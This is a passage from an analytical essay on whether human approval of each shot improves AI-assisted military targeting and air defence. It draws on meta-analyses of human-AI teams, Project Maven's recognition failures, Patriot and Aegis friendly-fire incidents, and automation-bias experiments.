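| Stops 20% of wrong proposals | 80 | 45 | 125 | 2.25 |

The break-even factor is how many times worse a wrong strike must be than a lost target before the review does more good than harm. The weaker reviewer prevents 20 wrong strikes and loses 45 valid targets, so the factor is 45 ÷ 20 = 2.25. In general, it is (1 − *p*)*w* ÷ *pr*.

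For many attacks, the threshold of 2.25 is easy to meet. Most people would say that bombing a bus is far more than twice as bad as letting a lorry escape, especially if someone can attack the lorry tomorrow. The threshold is harder to meet when the lost target is a missile heading for a barracks, because then a wrong veto also kills people. The same reviewer can therefore be worth having for air strikes but not for missile defence. Targets that escape while the reviewer is still deciding also count towards *w*, so a slow reviewer must judge targets more accurately to justify the delay.

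Review also becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. If only 1% of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, there are 10 bad ones. With the same habits as before, each reviewer loses about 50 valid targets, while the good reviewer stops eight bad proposals and the weak one stops two. The break-even factor is then about 6 for the good reviewer and 25 for the weak one. Review is easy to justify when the software is poor. According to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, early detections from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to find objects in drone video with AI, were wrong more than half the time. When half the proposals are wrong, even the weak reviewer breaks even at a factor of 0.25.

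*p* also depends on the mix of friends and enemies the machine encounters. In Iraq in 2003, the American crews of Patriot air-defence batteries had prepared for heavy missile attacks that never came. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon task force's count for the first 30 days of nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties, almost all of them friendly. A radar that recognised every real attack and mistook only one sortie in a thousand for a missile would have proposed nine correct targets and 41 wrong ones, so 82% of its proposals would have been wrong. The same radar would hardly ever be wrong during a barrage of missiles with few friendly aircraft about. An error rate from a test range is therefore of little use unless the range had the same mix of friends and enemies as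 the war.

### Different mistakes, and knowing whose they are

The reviewer in the example does well or badly depending on whether they make the same mistakes as the program. Researchers measure this with the error correlation, which is 0 if the two members' errors are unrelated and 1 if both always fail on the same items. If each wrongly passed or wrongly stopped proposal counts as the reviewer's error, the correlation with the program is about 0.18 for the reviewer who catches 80 bad proposals and about 0.68 for the one who catches 20.

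The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Doctors and AI models made systematically different errors. Because these errors had low correlation, they cancelled out in mixed groups, which did better than doctors or models alone. Kraus recounts that during a live American raid, Maven's algorithm detected somebody hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Most of the software's detections were wrong, so its mistakes must have differed a good deal from the screeners'.

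Even if a person and a machine make different mistakes, pairing them doesn't help if the person can't tell which of them is wrong. Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who vetoes a random fifth of the proposals stops 20 wrong strikes and 180 right ones, and one in ten of the remaining strikes is still wrong. To make the remaining strikes more accurate, the reviewer has to veto a larger share of the wrong proposals (*r*) than of the right ones (*w*).

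*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) formalizes both conditions, low error correlation and reliable confidence, in a theorem. It considers yes-or-no questions on which each member gives an answer and a level of confidence. If the two agree, there is no choice to make. If they disagree, exactly one is right, and going with the more confident member helps only if confidence is a reliable sign of being right. As the error correlation rises, disagreements become rarer, and in a larger share of them both members are close to guessing. Above some level of correlation, no rule for combining answers and confidence can beat the better member.

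The paper's predictions have a correlation of 0.94 with the accuracy of 4,000 human-AI pairs labelling photographs, but its numerical threshold is less dependable. The simple formula holds only for members who are right slightly more than half the time, yet the paper applies it to a pair with 80% accuracy and allows an error correlation of up to 0.8. The paper also says that near-perfect members' errors must be almost uncorrelated, which is the opposite of what the formula implies. The theorem is better used to explain why teams fail than to set a figure in a weapon's specification.

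A reviewer is more likely to catch a program's errors with information from a separate source. Someone who sees only the program's cropped image, already labeled "tank", is likely to make the same errors. The F-15E crew over Serbia could correct headquarters because they had their own live picture. A second sensor or a call to an observer on the ground also gives the reviewer separate information.

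Adding an explanation to the machine's answer may not reduce errors further. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 experiment with logic puzzles, participants first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI they knew to be right about 76% of the time, and then its explanation. Seeing the answer made them more accurate. The explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy, which is a problem for anyone who has to decide when to overrule the machine.

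### What experiments on teams have found

The largest body of evidence on whether real teams meet these conditions comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The paper combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expresses each of the resulting 370 comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

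On average, teams of a person and an AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so leaving the task to that one would have produced a higher average score.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the team outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

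Teams also did worse than the better of the person or the machine alone on tasks that required a choice between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). On tasks such as writing or making images they seemed to do better (*g* = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. The experiments resemble targeting more than their subject matter suggests, because approving a target is also a choice between fixed options. In more than 95% of the systems, the person also made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an operator who approves each shot does.

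There are two reasons not to apply the negative result directly to weapons. First, the comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because the better member is picked after the scores are known, so luck as well as skill affects the choice. Second, and more important, a plain accuracy score counts wrong strikes and lost targets equally. In the example, the weak reviewer raises total errors from 100 to 125 but cuts wrong strikes from 100 to 80. An army that cares much more about wrong strikes than about lost targets could reasonably keep that team, even though it is less accurate overall than the machine alone.

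#### Military tasks

Few experiments have used both military images and military participants. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, classify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The cadets then received advice and could change their answers. In the easier rounds, they switched to an algorithm's wrong advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for members of the public of similar age and education, which is encouraging for *r*.

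The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes cadets who had already given the right answer, so it may make *w* look worse than it is. The experiment can't test complementarity, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and the algorithm therefore had no accuracy of its own for a team to beat. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports that, in other simulated decisions about whether to kill, random advice from a robot made participants about 20% less accurate.

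In a US Air Force experiment in autumn 2025, AI tools from half a dozen companies did better than American, Canadian and British personnel at a key part of planning operations, according to Breaking Defense (2026). An earlier round dealt with matching aircraft and weapons to targets. Officials praised the results, but The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the algorithms could still propose bad or nonsensical options. A planner will probably catch a nonsensical option, but a plausible plan against the wrong building is much harder to catch. A contest between machines and people does not show how often a planner working with the machine would catch such a plan.

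In image recognition, human analysts were recently more accurate than software. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* cites figures published by Bloomberg in February 2024 that show Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Teams tend to gain accuracy when the person is better than the machine, as the bird-watchers were. If the software becomes more accurate than the analysts, the hotel-review example becomes the better guide, and an arrangement that worked well for years could start to lower accuracy without anyone changing it.

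#### Newer AI, and dividing the work

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) looked at experiments with the generative AI that has appeared since 2022, such as chatbots and image generators, and found much the same pattern as the older study. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, teams of people and AI beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams fell short of the better member by more than in the older study (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. The main finding is more believable because the two studies agree despite using almost entirely different experiments.

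In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, whereas in the 2024 study they made no detectable difference. The puzzle experiment suggests the opposite, and the effect may depend on whether people can check the explanation against something. The more useful change is that teams in which people and AI did separate parts of a task performed better in the 2026 data, including when compared with the better member working alone. The 2024 study had only three experiments of this kind, too few to establish a gain. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this result does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

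An approval probably works better when the program and the operator answer different questions. If both judge whether an object is a tank, the less accurate one can only make the result worse, unless their errors differ. If the program finds tanks and the operator works out who lives next door and whether the attack is worth it, the operator adds a judgment the program has not attempted. This is close to Scharre's division between the essential operator and the moral agent. The drawback is that an operator who has stopped checking whether the object is a tank is no longer a fail-safe against the program misidentifying one.

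Some recent teams of people and machines have outperformed their better member without dividing the work so clearly. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock-ordering decisions with advice from a language model and a conventional planning algorithm scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, people with only the algorithm and the model with no person. But Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* that in earlier face-matching studies, people with AI advice never outperformed the AI alone.

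*Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) selected which people to pair with a machine and combined their separate judgments. The benefit was greatest when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. People somewhat less accurate than the machine could still improve the result, but people far less accurate made it worse. An army could do the same by testing its operators against the software and assigning the review to those who improve the result. It would need a record of how each operator and the machine performed on the same images.

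### Camouflage, snow and sea spray

Scharre argues for adding a person on the assumption that machines are brittle and people are not. Field experience still supports the assumption about machines for software that recognises objects.

Maven's history is the best public record of how detection algorithms perform in unfamiliar conditions. Its first algorithms learned from drone video of the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that once they worked tolerably in the desert, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. A program that mistakes a wrecked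 tank for an intact one will propose hitting it again.

The Americans recovered by collecting satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and having the companies retrain their algorithms. By May 2022, about three months into the invasion, an American corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, according to Kraus. This kind of brittleness can therefore be fixed within months if someone notices the failure and can gather new pictures, though three months is a long time at the start of a war.

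Recognition at sea has been slower to improve. The military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, and its software has since recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the country's top general. Manson says accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". Some algorithms have to work on boats with a single camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

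Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test, using camouflage, in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a modern detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well it identifies and locates vehicles. The detector scored 86.6 on new photographs of uncovered vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under branches, netting or special camouflage that also hides them from infrared and other sensors. These were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was plainly visible and the hard part was telling the types apart. Detection from a drone a few thousand metres up would be harder.

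The researchers then used an image generator to paint camouflage onto the training photographs. When these altered images made up a quarter of the training set, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, and the score on uncovered vehicles did not fall. Even drawing crude black bars across the pictures raised the camouflaged score to 62.6. But the generator depicted multi-spectral camouflage poorly, and its images seem to have made the detector slightly worse at recognising vehicles that wore it. Adjusting the generator with 14 real examples solved that problem but lowered the overall score somewhat. The method works for camouflage that engineers have thought of and have pictures of, which gives an enemy good reason to use other kinds.

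General-purpose image models, which learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, are less fragile than the specialised ones of a decade ago. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) summarises earlier tests of one such model, CLIP. It withstood some changes in conditions better than older software, but its performance still fell significantly when researchers deliberately altered the images. The gap that Scharre assumed has therefore narrowed more for ordinary variation than for deliberate deception.

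These failures are dangerous for a team because the machine often gives no sign of them. ARI, an American policy group that wants a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal attacks, stresses that a model trained for one region can give confident, wrong answers in another. A reviewer who relies on the program's confidence score to decide which proposals to check will then check the wrong ones.

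Whether the person does any better than the machine depends on the deception. ARI cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit. A human driver would still see a stop sign, so here a reviewer's errors differ from the machine's and *r* should be high. But inflatable tanks are designed to fool human eyes, and netting and branches also fool people. Against these old tricks, a reviewer looking at the same picture may add very little, and adding a heat sensor may help more than adding a reviewer.

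Scharre also assumes that people cope well with the unfamiliar, but this has been tested much less. Stein and colleagues tested a detector on their camouflaged vehicles, but not soldiers. Manson reports that the Maven team struggled to establish whether its algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy.

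## Approval of each shot by a person

For decades, air-defence crews have approved shots prepared by machines, and wrongly approving or wrongly refusing a shot can kill people. Inquiries into the crews' mistakes provide some of the evidence about human accuracy that the Maven team lacked, and psychologists have produced similar mistakes in the laboratory.

### One shot with C-RAM

C-RAM, short for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar, defends American bases against rockets and mortar rounds. Its gun, a land version of the Phalanx, first went to Iraq with the US Army in 2005.

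An engagement starts when a radar detects something in flight. Software tracks the object, calculates from its path where it will land, and sounds an alarm in that part of the base. Because helicopters and transport planes use the same airspace, the software also tracks friendly aircraft and marks a no-fire zone around each one. The operator then sees a track that the computer has classified as a threat. Scharre quotes a C-RAM operator who describes the job as a final fail-safe. The operator verifies that the object is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the shot. The gun then fires automatically, at up to 75 rounds a second, while its own radar follows both the target and the bullets and a computer corrects the aim. Shells that miss self-destruct in the air so that they do not land on the surrounding town.

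The operator, who never aims the gun, repeats a check already provided by the no-fire zones. How much this second check helps depends on where the operator gets their information. Suppose the software fails to draw a zone around one helicopter in a thousand because its position report has not arrived, and the operator overlooks one in ten of those. If the two failures are unrelated, one helicopter in ten thousand is at risk. If the operator looks only at the same screen, which shows no helicopter, the second check adds nothing and one in a thousand remains at risk. An operator has information the software lacks if they have heard on the radio that a medical flight is due, or noticed that the track has turned, which a mortar round cannot do.

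Approval of each shot works better for C-RAM than for most air defences. An unguided round follows a predictable path, and refusing a shot is less likely to be fatal when the alarm has already sent people to shelter. The approval button also has only one meaning, unlike the order that led to the second Patriot accident described below.

### Why a pause limits the damage

The pause before each shot can also keep one failure from becoming several, which is why Scharre calls it a natural fail-safe. A weapon that fires without approval has greater damage potential (the harm it can do before someone corrects it), even if each shot is no more likely to be wrong.

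A battery with 16 missiles might have a software fault that makes it treat every passing friendly aircraft as an enemy. Suppose the operator has the same chance each time of recognising the mistake before approving a shot, and shuts the battery down once they do. If that chance is 80%, the battery fires an average of 0.25 missiles at friendly aircraft before the operator stops it. At 20%, the average is just under four. Without approval, the battery can fire all 16. Even a poor reviewer therefore cuts a run of failures short, which is a better reason to keep one than their effect on any single shot.

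A crew that learns it has just shot down a friendly aircraft will distrust the next alert, so it should be more likely to catch the fault after the first mistake. This requires the crew to find out what it hit before it approves another shot.

### The two Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's long-range air-defence missile. In its semi-automatic mode a person approves each shot, while in its automatic mode a person supervises the system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is the fullest insider account of the system's failures. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the 2003 accidents.

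The engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, and early studies found its automatic logic too brittle for that setting. The Army at first told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that left too little time for step-by-step human control, so crews switched to automatic. The Army left the war with great confidence in the mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this would end badly. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training.

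#### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar emissions, so the battery appeared to be the target. A British military inquiry later found that the computer's criteria were very broad, because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide and nobody had tailored them to Iraq.

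The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. The inquiry thought that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed without its crew knowing. The battery also lacked the codes for one type of IFF challenge. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited its access to wider information about which aircraft were in the air.

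The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused far more on recognising generic threats than on spotting false alarms. They accepted the computer's classification of the Tornado and fired, killing both airmen. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

#### The F/A-18

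After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". In effect, firing now required a person's approval, since nothing would launch if the crew did nothing.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit reported an incoming ballistic missile. Investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's predicted position, it switched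 on its own radar seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 there and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, and the design of the procedure supports his view. The person who took the action that released the weapon did not realise that it was an authorisation, because the order meant something different in automatic mode than in ordinary speech. Requiring a person's approval can work as a check only if the person cannot give it by accident.

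The ten days between the two accidents gave the Army time to learn of the first failure and change its procedure. The change addressed the right danger but created a new one. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in that war, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Hawley points out that permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile.

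### Two engagements in 11, and 41,000 sorties

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of which (18%) were against friendly aircraft. He classes all 11 as ballistic-missile engagements, though the battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. With so few engagements, the record is compatible with an underlying fratricide rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

The other figure is the Pentagon task force's count of 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. Two losses in 41,000 is about one in 20,000, so a manufacturer could truthfully say that the system left 99.995% of the sorties unharmed, even though nearly one in five of its engagements hit a friendly aircraft. An air commander can use the rate per sortie to estimate roughly how much danger the Patriot adds to each flight, although many of those flights never came near a battery, so the risk was higher for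 those that did. The rate per engagement is closer to what an operator needs when the computer classifies a track on the screen as a missile.

The two figures also show why tests had not settled the matter. To be 95% confident that a system shoots at fewer than one in 20,000 friendly aircraft, testers would need about 60,000 friendly passes without a mistake, which no test range offers. The crews had to rely on judgement, and few had seen enough false alarms to know that a lone "missile" on a quiet night, with hundreds of friendly aircraft about, was quite likely to be something else.

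In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" Vane described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley doubts that training alone can solve this, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then quickly understanding a complicated situation when the machine is wrong. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of how regulations classify it.

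### When the crew is wrong and the machine is right

The Patriot crews trusted their computers too much, but the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made roughly the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system show that the aircraft was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one of them had read a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Navy investigators believed that he had left his equipment pointed at the airport while the airliner flew on, and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

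The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible F-14. His two missiles killed all 290 people on board the airliner. The inquiry attributed the misreading to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to interpret the data as confirming one. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and had judged it no threat.

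Aegis displayed the aircraft's correct altitude and code but did not offer a conclusion about what it was. The crew misread or misreported the data, so the captain, who relied on them, never got a correct picture. If Aegis had reported that the aircraft was probably civilian, that might have helped, provided the captain believed it. The West Point paper by Kahn and colleagues goes further than the inquiry. It says that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the answer. It presents this as algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

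#### USS Gettysburg

Both kinds of failure occurred in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. That night they responded to American air strikes sooner than the Navy had expected, and commanders diverted some of the strike aircraft to help intercept drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's captain was surprised to learn of this diversion. People aboard the cruiser then came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. They had two approaching jets labelled as "unknown" and later mistook at least one for an anti-ship missile.

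The equipment that should have corrected them was not working properly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on repeated failures of the ship's IFF system and of Link 16, the data network through which aircraft report their positions. The sailors on watch did not know about the IFF fault. The crew had also reduced the coverage of the cruiser's main radar for a helicopter landing until shortly before they fired, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble. Investigators also found that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group.

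The captain decided to fire. The first jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The crew of a second jet saw the explosion and then saw the cruiser launch another missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Somebody said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the watch officer responsible gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

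In this case, the pause between shots did not help the second crew. The first aircraft had already exploded when the second missile left the ship, but the people approving the shots did not know what they had hit. They may have stopped in time to spare the third aircraft, though published accounts do not explain why they held back.

The investigators blamed the captain most. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention the faulty equipment. This omission seems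 strange because a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent over $55 million after the accident correcting Aegis deficiencies, a problem that went beyond one ship's crew.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, before the Navy released its report. He believes that one operator had received a valid friendly reply from the jet. He also believes that another recognised the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the software. He adds that someone aboard the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly but did not insist. Eyer relied on unnamed contacts and admits that only the ship's captain knew the full sequence of events. The released investigation supports his account of the faulty equipment and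 weak backup, but the Navy blacked out too much of it to confirm the rest. If he is right, the person who had to approve the shot didn't have the correct identification that several others had.

Accidents of this kind have continued during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss of three American fighters in March to Kuwaiti air defences. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites unnamed sources who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If a single pilot shot down all three, the incident weakens Scharre's claim that human mistakes tend to stay separate. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz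 on 4 December 2026. The investigation is still open. The Pentagon has announced that it will use the term "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

### Automation bias in experiments

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that over-reliance is a greater danger than the technology itself. The shoot-downs support this only in part, because both Patriot accidents began with a machine error and the Gettysburg's crew had faulty equipment. But they show why it matters how often people accept a wrong answer, which can be measured better in experiments than from accidents.

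In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. When a computer aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid told them to do something that the gauges showed to be wrong, they obeyed about 65% of the time. They could have caught both kinds of error by checking the gauges, but many didn't.

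#### Nine countries and one academy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants did the aircraft task that the West Point cadets later repeated. They completed five practice rounds and then ten timed ones, most of which came with advice that was randomly right or wrong. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

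Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them, so their rate of giving in to contrary advice could have been up to twice as high. With an AI adviser, the rate depended on how much people knew about AI, though not in a straight line:

| Background in AI | Switching rate at lowest level | Peak rate | Switching rate at highest level |
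|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Factual knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Practical experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI distrust it somewhat, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot trust it about the right amount. The first two parts are plausible, but the third does not follow from these numbers. A switch counts the same whether the advice was good or bad, so a low switching rate could mean well-judged trust or stubbornness. The participants also did barely better than chance, getting 53% of practice answers right. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, unlike a trained radar operator.

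The West Point cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may account for this. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and in the nine-country study each additional correct practice answer made people about one percentage point less likely to switch answers. The surveys also took place in different years, and between the first in 2022 and the second in 2025, ChatGPT appeared and most people learned something about AI's mistakes.

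The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one still in development, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The paper treats this as a sign of good judgement. In a real unit it would be, as long as the description was accurate, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had also heard that their system was reliable. In the experiment, the tested adviser was wrong just as often as the untested one, so the cadets were influenced by a label unrelated to the adviser's accuracy.

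#### Decisions to kill

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger effects in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the images again without its mark and said which it was. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile. Beforehand, the researchers had shown participants pictures of civilian victims of drone strikes to make them take the decision seriously, and had told them that the robot could be wrong. When the robot disagreed, participants still changed their answer in most cases. Their accuracy dropped from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

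Holbrook's participants probably differed from the West Point cadets in large part because they had less to check. In the easier rounds, the cadets had a picture with enough detail to compare with a written guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a briefly shown image. Poorer evidence also mattered in the nine-country study, where harder rounds that hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points. Operators will rely on the machine when their own evidence is poor, and they have some reason to do so.

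The form of the computer's advice also affects how well people decide. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, studied people who redirected simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it made worse decisions than those who had to work through the options with less help. Ericka Rovira and colleagues (2007) found something similar in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*, in which participants matched enemy targets with friendly weapons. Wrong advice worsened their decisions more when the computer recommended a choice than when it only organised the information.

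All these experiments are probably too optimistic about how well people would catch a weapon's errors, because the machines in them made mistakes every few minutes, whereas a good air-defence system might go for months without one. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, report that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. As a machine improves, its operators check it less and become more likely to miss each remaining error.

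### Remedies

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend combining training, better design and better organisational processes. Experiments support several measures of these kinds, though the participants were mostly students and pilots.

#### Training

People check a machine more carefully after seeing it fail than after only being told that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Students who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only received a warning, but they still did not check everything they should have.

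The Army has adopted part of this approach. Hawley reports that Patriot trainees now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn how to query the computer's classifications. But the training is not much longer than before, and crews still make the same kinds of mistake in operational tests when events depart from the script. He wants hard cases that force trainees to think, instead of drills they can pass by rote. He also thinks simulators have limits, because extreme situations that need skilled intervention are difficult to train for, and routine training does not always build the skills they require. The Navy introduced 15 training initiatives after the Gettysburg shoot-down, according to The War Zone, but has published no results showing whether they work.

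#### A second person

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), the best-known test of adding a second operator, compared two-person crews with individuals. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the computer had not flagged (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong instructions (errors of commission). Training on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

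Both people in those crews had the same instruments, which may be why the second one added so little. The captain of the Sides was on another ship with his own crew and was not in the same gunfight. Even a well-placed second person helps only if someone listens, and the "forceful backup" that the Navy found lacking on the Gettysburg means that a junior sailor who disagrees must say so loudly enough to stop the captain. In a separate study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors if they expected to have to justify their accuracy, so it matters what a crew thinks its superiors will ask about afterwards. If superiors ask only about missed missiles, crews will launch more often.

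#### Showing doubt on the display

A display can help by showing the machine's confidence in each answer. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration*, tested this on 30 flying instructors who used an aid to diagnose ice on a simulated aircraft. Some knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others also saw its changing confidence in the current diagnosis. The second group followed bad advice less often and had fewer stalls.

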